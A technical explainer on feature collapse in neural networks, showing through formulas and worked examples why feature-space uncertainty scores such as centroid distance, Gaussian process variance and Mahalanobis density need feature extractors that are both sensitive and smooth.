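# Feature collapse in neural networks, and the sensitivity and smoothness that feature-space uncertainty estimates need

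## How uncertainty is read from a network's features

Feature collapse occurs when a neural network maps clearly different inputs to the same or nearly the same internal representation. A network can do this and still classify its test set very well. But feature collapse undermines methods that estimate how unfamiliar an input is from where its representation lies relative to those of the training data. If an unfamiliar input's representation lies among those of the training data, these methods assign it low uncertainty, and the error goes unnoticed.

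A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor f is the whole network without its output layer. It turns an input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector f(x), and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. The output layer turns f(x) into one probability per class, usually with the softmax formula:

P(y = c | x) = exp(w_c · f(x) + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · f(x) + b_k)

Here w_c and b_c are the weights and bias learned for class c, and w_c · f(x) + b_c is the logit of that class. For a sense of scale, an image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that reduces each of these images to 640 features.

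Inputs from the distribution that produced the training data are in-distribution. Inputs from elsewhere are out-of-distribution (OOD), and trained networks tend to make large errors on them (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*). *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot for weather enquiries. Users can type anything, and most possible inputs have nothing to do with weather, but softmax still distributes a total probability of one across the chatbot's weather-request classes. The chatbot therefore needs another signal to determine when it should abstain.

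### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data. Under the working definition in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), it is high for an input unlike anything in the training set and falls once the model has trained on that input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not reduce it. For example, a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or an 8 stays ambiguous however many digits the network has trained on.

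The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of convention. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features available to it. For example, some cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are impossible to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels. That uncertainty is aleatoric if only those images are available, but higher-resolution images would remove much of it.

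Confusing the two causes problems in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next and should pick those the network can still learn from. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on a pool of 1,000 clean handwritten digits and 60,000 deliberately ambiguous ones. Choosing the examples whose softmax probabilities had the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes) never brought accuracy above about 50%, because this method kept selecting digits that no label could clarify. Choosing the examples with the rarest features raised accuracy to 70% with 240 labels.

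### Why softmax confidence is a poor sign of unfamiliarity

The confidence of a softmax classifier is its highest class probability. It depends on where f(x) lies relative to the decision boundaries, the surfaces on which two classes get equal probability, and not on the distance of f(x) from the training data. For example, a classifier might have two classes and one feature, with training features clustered around −2 and +2 and a difference of 2f(x) between the two logits. At f(x) = 2, in the middle of a cluster, confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. At f(x) = 20, where there are no training data, confidence is even higher, within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1.

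Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of the toy case for networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest logit and the others grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in that region, and it holds for almost every direction. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not stop the confidence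 from tending to 1.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In an experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues trained five softmax networks on the same one-dimensional toy problem. The entropy was reliably high where the classes overlapped. In a region outside the training data, it was low for some networks and high for others, so a single network's entropy there depended largely on chance in training.

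What should the classifier do instead? Liu and colleagues treat this as a game against nature, in which the labels of OOD inputs may be anything and the goal is the smallest worst-case loss. For a broad family of loss functions the best prediction is a mixture:

p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x is in-distribution) + (1/K) · P(x is OOD)

Here p_in is what the classifier learned from its data, and K is the number of classes. The mixture uses the classifier's prediction on familiar inputs and spreads the probability evenly across the classes on the rest. This requires an estimate of how familiar x is, which the softmax layer does not provide.

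### Measuring distance between features

The obvious estimate is the distance from x to the training data, but that distance has little meaning between raw images. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by half a stripe changes nearly every pixel but not the content, while a small object that changes the meaning of a scene may occupy only a few pixels. Features come from a network that has learned which patterns matter for telling the classes apart, and the hope is that distances between them follow content more closely. Three scores build on this idea.

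The simplest measures the distance to a class centroid, a typical feature vector for the class. In the version of van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, a method with the short name DUQ, a radial basis function kernel turns that distance into a number between 0 and 1:

K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

The centroid e_c has n coordinates and is a running average of the transformed training features of class c. W_c is a learned matrix for that class, and the length scale σ sets how quickly K_c falls with distance from the centroid. The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and the input counts as uncertain when even that value is small. With σ = 0.1, the setting used for CIFAR-10, a typical deviation of 0.1 per coordinate gives K_c ≈ 0.61, and a deviation of 0.3 gives about 0.01. Unlike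 softmax probabilities, the K_c values need not sum to one, so they can all be near zero when the input fits none of the classes.

This score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues object that an ambiguous input falls between two centroids and, because the kernel decays so fast, can look as remote as an input unlike any class. Training can reduce this problem by moving the centroids of overlapping classes closer together. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this happening on a toy problem in their 2020 paper, but they had no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

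A Gaussian process replaces the few centroids with the whole training set. It is a probability distribution over functions, and a kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points go together. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between the points, for example k(x, x′) = exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²/2). The uncertainty at a new input x* is then the variance

u(x*) = 1 − k*ᵀ V k*

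where k* lists the kernel values between x* and every training input, and V is a matrix that the training data fix. Far from all the training features every entry of k* is close to zero, and u(x*) returns to 1, its value before any data arrived. With a single noise-free training point the variance is 1 − exp(−d²) at feature distance d: zero at the point itself, 0.63 at d = 1 and 0.98 at d = 2. The predicted logits return to their prior mean of zero in the same way, which makes the class probabilities even, as the mixture above demands.

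Exact Gaussian processes are too slow for large training sets because the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. Faster approximations can lose the high uncertainty away from the data that makes Gaussian processes attractive. SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random features. In 2021 van Amersfoort and colleagues tested SNGP on a one-dimensional regression with a gap in the data. Its uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it shrank to about the same level as in the regions full of data. Their own approximation, which summarises the training set by a small number of learned points, kept the uncertainty in the gap.

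Density is the third measure. Gaussian discriminant analysis fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the training features, with a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that records how widely the features spread in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use one covariance for all classes and score an input by

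M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the data. Suppose the features have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another. A shift of 2 gives an unremarkable squared distance of 1 along the wide axis, but 16 along the narrow one. In their method DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues fit a separate covariance to each class and sum the class densities, weighting each class y by q(y), to get q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y), where z = f(x). They treat an input with low q(z) as unfamiliar.

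Both versions need only one pass through the training data after ordinary training has finished. It is less clear whether the features really form Gaussian clouds. Lee and colleagues point out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax formula. But a softmax layer can also be used with features of many other shapes, so its use does not show that the features are Gaussian, and they claim only that the features "might" be. Their better evidence is that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance matched the accuracy of the softmax layer.

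These scores all use distance or density as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty because both change as that uncertainty should when data is added. A point far from the training data is no longer far once it joins the training set. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on increasingly large fractions of a digit dataset, the feature density of the inputs rose while the softmax entropy stayed roughly constant. This is consistent with feature density reflecting uncertainty that more data can reduce and softmax entropy reflecting uncertainty that it cannot.

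### How researchers compare scores

Uncertainty scores can have different scales. A variance may lie between 0 and 1, for example, while a Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit. Such scores are usually compared by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random in-distribution one. For example, if three familiar images have uncertainties 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, only one of the nine possible pairs is in the wrong order (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't provide a threshold for flagging an input as OOD, and each value applies only to the pair of datasets used to compute it.

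Many studies test whether a network trained on CIFAR-10 can distinguish its images from those in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.944 for the entropy of one softmax network, so about one in eighteen pairs of images, one from each dataset, was ranked in the wrong order. Softmax outputs thus give some sign of unfamiliarity on such images, though a weak one. With a different network, Lee and colleagues measured 0.899 for the highest softmax probability and 0.939 for the Mahalanobis score on the final features, before adding their refinements.

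The baseline that single-network methods hope to match is the deep ensemble. It consists of several networks, usually five, that start from different random weights and train independently, and its prediction is the average of theirs. Disagreement among them measures epistemic uncertainty:

epistemic uncertainty ≈ entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If one network gives a class 99% and another gives it 1%, each is confident but their average is an even split, so the difference between the entropy of the average and the average entropy is large. If both give 50%, the average is the same but the difference is zero, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. In Mukhoti and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, an ensemble of five networks raised the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.977, using the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026)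 still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard. Hofman, Damke and colleagues found in *probly* (2026) that an ensemble clearly beat a single network at recognising images far from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

An ensemble's uncertainty estimates fail when its members all extrapolate the same way. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an ensemble on a two-dimensional toy problem of two interlocking crescents. Its networks learned nearly the same diagonal boundary between the classes, so the ensemble was confident everywhere except along that boundary.

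The more common complaint about ensembles is that memory and computing time grow in proportion to the number of networks. In the 2020 measurements of van Amersfoort and colleagues, one pass through the training data took 21 seconds for a softmax network and therefore 105 for five. Their distance-based network took 103 seconds because its training included a penalty that was slow to compute. At test time, however, it was about four times as fast as the ensemble and only 25% slower than a single softmax network. The time per prediction matters most for a car or a medical device that must decide in real time. Gillis and Trappenberg rate these single-pass methods as equal to ensembles at detecting OOD inputs, but the rating is coarse, and the main evidence they list for it is the paper that introduced DDU.

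### What the scores take for granted

All three formulas depend on the input x only through f(x), so two inputs with the same feature vector get the same score, however different their pixels are. If f places an OOD image on top of a cluster of training features, the nearest centroid is close, the Gaussian process variance is low and the density is high, so all three scores indicate that the image is familiar. A better kernel or a more flexible density cannot correct this, because f has already removed the difference between the image and the training data. All three scores therefore depend on the features preserving the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Researchers make this requirement precise as limits on how far f may shrink or stretch distances.

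## What sensitivity and smoothness require, and what happens when either fails

Sensitivity and smoothness limit how much a feature extractor may shrink or stretch distances. Mukhoti and colleagues write them as one inequality, which must hold for every pair of inputs x and y:

K_L · d(x, y) ≤ d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K_U · d(x, y)

In the outer terms, d measures the distance between inputs, and in the middle term it measures the distance between their features. Both distances are usually Euclidean, though the inequality allows others. The left half is the sensitivity condition, which requires inputs 1 apart to have features at least K_L apart. The right half is the smoothness condition, which requires the features of those inputs to be at most K_U apart. K_L must be above zero and K_U must be finite. A function that meets both conditions is called bi-Lipschitz.

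The function f(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁, 0.5x₂) doubles the length of every step along x₁, halves it along x₂, and changes the length of any other step by a factor between 0.5 and 2, so K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has no positive K_L, because two inputs that differ only in x₂ get the same feature.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, call the ratio K_U/K_L the distortion of the function. It is 4 in the example. Multiplying all the features by ten multiplies both constants by ten but leaves the distortion unchanged, so the ratio is more informative about the geometry than either constant. Liu and colleagues required in 2020 that K_L be below 1 and K_U above 1. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, require only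 that both be positive and finite, with K_L the smaller. The difference hardly matters, because rescaling the features can always put the two constants on either side of 1.

Smoothness on very short steps guarantees smoothness over any distance. If f stretches no short step by more than a factor of K_U, the same bound holds between any two inputs x and y, because the straight path between them consists of short steps. Sensitivity to short steps doesn't guarantee sensitivity over longer distances. For example, the function f(t) = (cos t, sin t) winds the number line around a circle. It preserves the length of every very short step, yet it maps t = 0 and t = 2π to the same point. A network can therefore respond to every small change in its input and still give two distant inputs identical features.

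### Total and partial collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced the term "feature collapse" in 2020 for the mapping of OOD inputs to the features of in-distribution ones. Liu and colleagues use it more widely, for any distinct inputs that get the same features. The wider use includes some harmless cases, such as a classifier giving two photographs of the same cat equal features, and van Amersfoort and colleagues note that collapsing features can improve accuracy. Collapse harms uncertainty estimates when an unfamiliar input gets the same features as a familiar one.

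For two clearly different inputs x and y, collapse is total if f(x) = f(y). It is partial if their features differ, but so little compared with other distances in the feature space that noise hides the difference. Noise here means anything that blurs the features or the model fitted to them, such as rounding, errors in a covariance matrix estimated from limited data, or a constant added to keep a calculation stable.

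K_L determines how much noise is too much. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that a bi-Lipschitz function is invertible and that its lower constant, K_L, limits how much the inverse can stretch distances. An error of size ε in the features can therefore correspond to a difference of up to ε/K_L in the input. With K_L = 0.5, a feature error of 0.1 can hide input differences of up to 0.2. With K_L = 0.01, the same error can hide differences of up to 10. The value of K_L at which partial collapse begins therefore depends on the noise.

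The standard illustration of feature collapse comes from a 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues. The training data are two Gaussian blobs in the plane, one per class. A grid of points around the blobs belongs to neither class, and a star marks one of these points. An unconstrained network maps the whole plane to a single line in feature space, which moves the star from an empty region onto the data of one class. A second network uses residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances. This network roughly preserves the points' relative positions, so the star stays away from both blobs.

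To see why a line is enough for the classifier, suppose the blobs are round, equally wide, and centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The best decision rule uses only x₁, so a network that discards x₂ classifies the blobs as well as one that keeps it. But it also gives the point (2, 10) the same feature as (2, 0), the centre of a class. The picture, which uses one trained network of each kind, shows that collapse can happen on a trivial task, but not how often it happens on images.

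Mukhoti and colleagues looked for feature collapse on images. They trained several networks on a mixture of clean and ambiguous handwritten digits, fitted Gaussians to the features, and compared the feature densities of the digits with those of small pictures of clothing. The densities overlapped for LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections, but not for a residual network with spectral normalisation. This is consistent with feature collapse, but the networks differ in their whole architecture as well as in spectral normalisation. Density is also a single number, so two inputs can have the same density even if their features are far apart, and overlapping densities therefore don't establish that the features overlap.

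### Why ordinary test results do not reveal collapse

A network's test inputs normally come from the same distribution as its training inputs, so test accuracy depends only on where the network maps inputs from that distribution. In the two-blob example, the network that discards x₂ has the best possible accuracy. In 2021, Van Amersfoort and colleagues extended this point to test log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the correct outputs. It evaluates uncertainty, but only on in-distribution inputs, so they reject it as a way to compare methods when features may have collapsed.

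Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, tried to show this directly. They trained two small networks to separate two interlocking crescents. One was an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 17 units, and the other had an extra layer that compares features with learned reference vectors. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but in a two-dimensional projection of the features, the classes overlapped in the ordinary network and separated in the other one.

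The conclusion that accuracy cannot reveal collapse is right, but the plot is weak evidence for it. If a network's last layer uses a straight boundary in feature space and classifies 99% of inputs correctly, the features must keep the two classes apart, so the overlap in the plot is probably a product of the projection. The plot also compares two familiar classes, while the collapse that matters for uncertainty is between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detecting that collapse requires inputs from outside the training distribution.

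### Why total collapse is beyond repair

No score that uses only the features can distinguish inputs with equal features. This includes the centroid, Gaussian process and density scores. Any such score has the form S(f(x)) for some function S, so if f(x) = f(y), then S(f(x)) = S(f(y)). This holds however complicated S is, even if S is a second neural network trained on thousands of labelled OOD examples.

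This puts a ceiling on AUROC. Suppose a share p of the OOD inputs have features with exactly the same distribution as the features of familiar inputs. On that share every score performs at chance, 0.5. Even if a score ranks all the remaining OOD inputs perfectly, its AUROC is at most

0.5 · p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 − p/2

If a fifth of the OOD inputs have collapsed in this way, no score based on f(x) alone can exceed 0.9. Exceeding that limit requires either a different f or information from outside f(x), such as the raw input, an earlier layer or another network.

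Smoothness alone does not prevent feature collapse. The smoothness condition requires that features change by at most K_U times the change in the input. As van Amersfoort and colleagues observed in 2020, a constant function satisfies this for every K_U, however small, because its features never change. Yet it collapses the feature space completely, since it gives every input the same features.

Franchi and colleagues go further and argue that a very small K_U makes collapse worse. Their argument uses a theorem about inputs x whose coordinates are independent and normal with variance σ². If a single feature f(x) has smoothness constant K, then

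P( |f(x) − mean of f| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2K²σ²) )

Features cluster more tightly around their mean as K falls. With σ = 1, the probability that a feature lies more than 3 from its mean is at most 2.2% for K = 1, and at most about 3 in 100 million for K = 0.5.

Whether the crowding does harm depends on what else stays fixed. Halving every feature halves K and all the distances between points, but leaves their arrangement unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same, and so does a kernel score if its length scale is also halved. Van Amersfoort and colleagues initialised their length scale in 2021 to the average distance between the features of 1,000 random training inputs, which adjusts for uniform shrinkage automatically. The theorem shows that a low K_U leaves less room between features when the noise has a fixed size, but not that it pushes unfamiliar inputs onto familiar ones.

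### How much distortion a distance score can tolerate

With both conditions in place, it is possible to say when distances between features must separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The simplest score to analyse is the distance from f(x) to the nearest training feature:

s(x) = min_t ‖f(x) − f(t)‖, where t runs over the training inputs

Suppose every familiar input lies within r of some training input, and every OOD input lies at least R from all of them. A familiar input x has a training input t within r, so by smoothness f(t) lies within K_U · r of f(x). The nearest training feature cannot be further away than that, so s(x) ≤ K_U · r. For an OOD input y, sensitivity keeps every training feature at least K_L · R away, so s(y) ≥ K_L · R. If

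K_L · R > K_U · r

then any threshold between the two values separates familiar from OOD inputs without a single error. Dividing both sides by K_L · r gives R/r > K_U/K_L. In words, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as a ratio, must exceed the distortion.

With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, R must exceed 4r. If r = 1, familiar inputs score at most 2 and OOD inputs at a distance of 5 or more score at least 2.5, so a threshold of 2.2 separates the two groups. With a smaller gap, an OOD input can score lower than a familiar one. This happens with f(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁, 0.5x₂) when the only training input is at the origin. The familiar input (1, 0) scores 2, while the OOD input (0, 3) scores 1.5, even though it is three times as far from the training input.

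The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a network may push OOD inputs much further out than K_L requires. The proof also uses only part of the inequality. It needs sensitivity only between OOD inputs and training inputs, so two OOD inputs can share the same features without harm, and so can two training inputs. It needs smoothness only between familiar inputs and the training inputs near them. A network can therefore support a perfect score without being bi-Lipschitz, as long as each property holds where the proof needs it.

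It matters that the score uses the nearest training input. Liu and colleagues (2020) formally define an input's distance from the training data as the average squared distance to all of it. Suppose the training data lie half at −2 and half at 2. The average squared distance is 8 at both points but only 4 at zero, so the empty middle would count as more familiar than the training data. The Gaussian process they actually use does not have this problem. With noise-free training points at −2 and 2 and a length scale of 1, its variance is zero at both points and about 0.96 in the middle.

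### A worked example of too little sensitivity

The difference between partial and total collapse shows up clearly in a small calculation. Let the training inputs come from a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and let the feature extractor be

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.01 · x₂)

The test point (0, 10) lies ten standard deviations from the mean, far beyond anything in a training set of realistic size. Its features are (0, 0.1), so its Euclidean distance from the mean feature is only 0.1. About 92% of the training inputs have features further from the mean. A centroid score with one length scale for all directions would rate the point as highly typical.

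The Mahalanobis distance does better because the fitted covariance matrix completely undoes the shrinkage. The variance of the second feature is only 0.01² = 0.0001, so the squared distance is 0.1²/0.0001 = 100 and the distance is 10, the same as in the input space.

The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which becomes unstable when some variances are close to zero. In practice, a common remedy is to add a small constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.01, the variance of the second feature rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101, and the test point's squared distance falls to 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99. The average squared distance of a training input, calculated in the same way, is about 1, so the distance no longer distinguishes the test point from a typical training input.

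The table repeats the calculation with other factors in place of 0.01.

| Factor on x₂ | Euclidean feature distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance with 0.01 added to each variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.95 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 7.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Adding 0.01 to a variance has the same effect as adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the feature. Dividing 0.1 by K_L = 0.01 gives 10, which is exactly how far out the test point lies. Adding one millionth to the variance instead of 0.01 brings the Mahalanobis distance back to 9.95. But a constant that small offers little protection against a poor covariance estimate, and that protection is the reason for adding a constant.

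With a factor of 0, the test point's features are (0, 0), which is the mean. The second variance is zero, so the plain Mahalanobis distance is undefined. Adding any positive constant to that variance makes the distance 0, so the test point looks more typical than almost every training input.

The full recovery in the third column also requires f to shrink x₂ by the same factor everywhere, which real networks don't do. Suppose instead that the second feature equals x₂ between −3 and 3, and beyond that range changes by only 0.01 for each unit of x₂. The training features then have a variance of almost exactly 1, and the covariance matrix shows no sign of the problem. The input (0, 3) gets a Mahalanobis distance of about 3, and (0, 10) gets about 3.07. Training features cannot show how a network treats regions without training data, which are the regions that matter for OOD detection.

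### A worked example of too little smoothness

Stretching causes the opposite error. Replace the factor 0.01 by 100, so that f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 100 · x₂), and use a kernel with length scale ℓ to compare an input with a training input t:

k(x, t) = exp( −‖f(x) − f(t)‖² / (2ℓ²) )

Suppose ℓ = 1 and a familiar input differs from its nearest training input by only 0.1, along x₂. Their features are 10 apart, so the kernel value is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². If the training set is sparse enough that no other training feature is nearer, the variance of a Gaussian process at this input is almost at its maximum of 1, and the familiar input is wrongly flagged as unknown.

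A longer length scale makes the input count as familiar, but it can do the same for an OOD input. With ℓ = 100, the first input's kernel value rises to exp(−0.005), or 0.995. Now take an OOD input that lies 10 away from its nearest training input along x₁. The function f leaves x₁ unchanged, so this input also lies 10 away in feature space, and its kernel value is 0.995 as well. Because f maps a difference of 0.1 in one direction and a difference of 10 in the other to the same feature distance, no score based on that distance alone can separate the two inputs, whatever the value of ℓ. The separation condition fails here because K_L · R and K_U · r both equal 10 when K_L = 1, K_U = 100, r = 0.1 and R = 10.

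This damage can in principle be reversed, unlike total collapse. Dividing the second feature by 100 restores the input, and the Mahalanobis distance does this automatically because that feature's variance is 10,000. Correction is much harder in a deep network because the network can stretch different directions in different parts of the input space, and one covariance matrix per class cannot capture that variation.

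Accuracy is also little help in choosing the length scale. On the two crescents, van Amersfoort and colleagues found in 2020 that a sensible uncertainty map required a length scale between 0.05 and 0.5, but accuracy did not depend on the length scale. On larger datasets they chose the value with the best validation accuracy. They conceded that this value might not be the best for OOD detection, but it worked well in practice.

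### The link to generalisation and robustness

Smoothness matters for predictions as well as for uncertainty scores. Test images differ from training images, so a classifier can generalise only if it treats similar images alike. If features change sharply between neighbouring inputs, what the output layer learned from the training features is of little use on the test features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues look for a network whose sensitivity is neither too low nor too high, because too much sensitivity could hurt generalisation and make training harder.

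Liu and colleagues connect the upper bound to adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand small input changes designed to alter the prediction. An input change of size δ moves the features by at most K_U · δ. If the features must move by at least m before the predicted class changes, then no input change smaller than m/K_U can alter the prediction. For m = 1, this safe distance is 0.5 if K_U = 2 and 0.01 if K_U = 100. Shrinking all the features does not increase the distance, because it reduces m and K_U by the same factor.

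The nearest-neighbour score is stable in the same way. When an input moves by δ, its score changes by at most K_U · δ. Noise of size 0.1 can shift the score by at most 0.2 if K_U = 2, but by up to 10 if K_U = 100, which would be enough to make familiar inputs look like outliers.

Sensitivity helps ensure that the features change when the input changes in a large and meaningful way. But it also requires the network to represent every change in the input to some degree, including changes unrelated to the labels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that this can make accurate classification harder.

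### What the two conditions leave open

A bi-Lipschitz feature extractor does not guarantee that the output layer estimates uncertainty correctly. Even with f(x) = x, which preserves every distance exactly, a softmax layer can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data.

Liu and colleagues therefore require both that the features preserve distances and that the output layer turn distance into uncertainty. In 2022 they tested each requirement alone and both together on the two crescents, with a six-layer residual network. Spectral normalisation with an ordinary output layer improved the features, but confidence stayed high far from the data. A Gaussian process output layer without spectral normalisation also left areas of high confidence away from the data, because the features had collapsed. Only the network with both changes had low confidence away from the training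 data. This is a toy problem in two dimensions, but it separates the two causes. The confidence maps are better evidence than the accompanying feature plots, which use t-SNE, a projection method that does not preserve distances.

The conditions also do not make the input distance meaningful. Liu and colleagues claimed in 2020 that a bi-Lipschitz network usually preserves a semantically meaningful distance rather than a naive one such as the squared difference between pixels. They reasoned that the upper bound keeps meaningless pixel changes from moving the features too much, while the lower bound keeps meaningful changes from moving them too little. But the inequality applies the same two constants to every change of a given size. Suppose d is the pixel distance, K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, and random noise and a new object each change the pixels by 10. The inequality allows the noise to move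 the features by 20 and the object to move them by only 5. The claim holds if d already reflects meaning, and Liu and colleagues do assume a suitable distance in their definitions. For sentences, they have in mind similarity of meaning rather than the number of words that differ.

Pixel distance is a doubtful substitute. Franchi and colleagues object that Euclidean distance is a very poor indicator of similarity in high-dimensional spaces, because most points are almost equally far apart. Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution with 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, are about 78 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only about 1. The effect is weaker for images, which have far more structure than random noise. But to the extent that it holds, R/r is close to 1, and even a network with very little distortion fails the separation condition.

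## Why ordinary training makes features collapse

Training can make features collapse in two ways. A classification loss doesn't penalise the network for discarding information that doesn't help predict the label. And when a Gaussian process and its input features are learned jointly, the training objective favours features that lie close together.

### A classification loss ignores what the labels do not need

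In 2020 van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated the effect of the loss using a problem with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, except that noise occasionally flips it. The best classifier therefore uses only the sign of x₁.

Suppose the noise flips 5% of the labels. The best prediction for any input with a positive x₁ is then 95% for the positive class, whatever the value of x₂. The second coordinate of the test input (1, 1000) lies 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, but the best classifier still gives this input the same 95% as the ordinary input (1, 0).

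Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, averages −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The features affect this loss only through those probabilities, so a network that keeps x₂ but gives it an output weight of zero has the same loss as one that discards it.

Other parts of training can break the tie. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes 0.05% per step and the loss doesn't push the weight back up, less than 1% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) point to two further influences in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Random crops and colour changes during training teach a network to ignore those changes. The output layer limits which features the loss can influence, because the gradient reaches the features only through the output weights. With ten classes,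 that gradient has at most nine independent directions at any step, even if there are 2,048 features.

Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ represents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give two examples. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about a wildly abnormal value. If it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine whether the detector should flag the point.

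Replacing the softmax layer with a distance score does not prevent feature collapse. The loss in DUQ, a centroid-based method, pulls the features of training inputs towards their class centroid, but it does not determine where the features of inputs far from the training data land.

### How much information networks discard in practice

The two-number example shows that a network can discard x₂ and still predict the label equally well, but it does not show that a network will do so. Yang and colleagues looked for the effect in datasets whose images all come from one visual domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Every class of slide shares the properties that distinguish slides from holiday snapshots, so those properties do not help predict the label.

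Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the training features, which is roughly the number of directions over which the features spread. It equals 3 if all the variance is split evenly over three directions. They trained a standard residual network with 2,048 features on eight such datasets. On six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were datasets of rock and rubbish photographs, where the ratios were about 62 and 13. The researchers attribute these high ratios to the variety of images within each class, which the network cannot remove without losing information it needs to predict the labels.

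A low effective rank describes the training features but does not by itself show where OOD inputs land. Yang and colleagues also measured how far features extend outside the main directions of the training features. In 38 of 40 train-test splits, the features of OOD inputs extended further on average than those of familiar ones. Some of the difference between them therefore remained, so the collapse was only partial, but even partial collapse can make a Mahalanobis score fail.

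An earlier paper by the same group makes a stronger claim. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, call it inevitable that training on a single domain removes all information about the domain. Their theorem concerns a representation z that keeps everything needed for the label y and minimises

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If the domain features are independent of the features that determine the class, the best z contains no information about the domain features.

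Ordinary cross-entropy has no term that penalises I(x; z), and Yang and colleagues concede that full compression may not occur in practice. The theorem also does not imply that OOD detection will fail, because it uses mutual information averaged over the training distribution. If no training image is purple, a feature that detects purple has the same value on every training image and carries no information by this measure. The theorem therefore allows a network to keep such a feature, which would reveal a purple OOD image.

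The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. When the 2025 study tested networks trained on medical images, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. In the 2026 study, networks pretrained on varied images lost effective rank as they trained on a single domain, while their OOD errors tended to rise. Features also shrink through neural collapse, in which each class's training features contract towards one point late in training.

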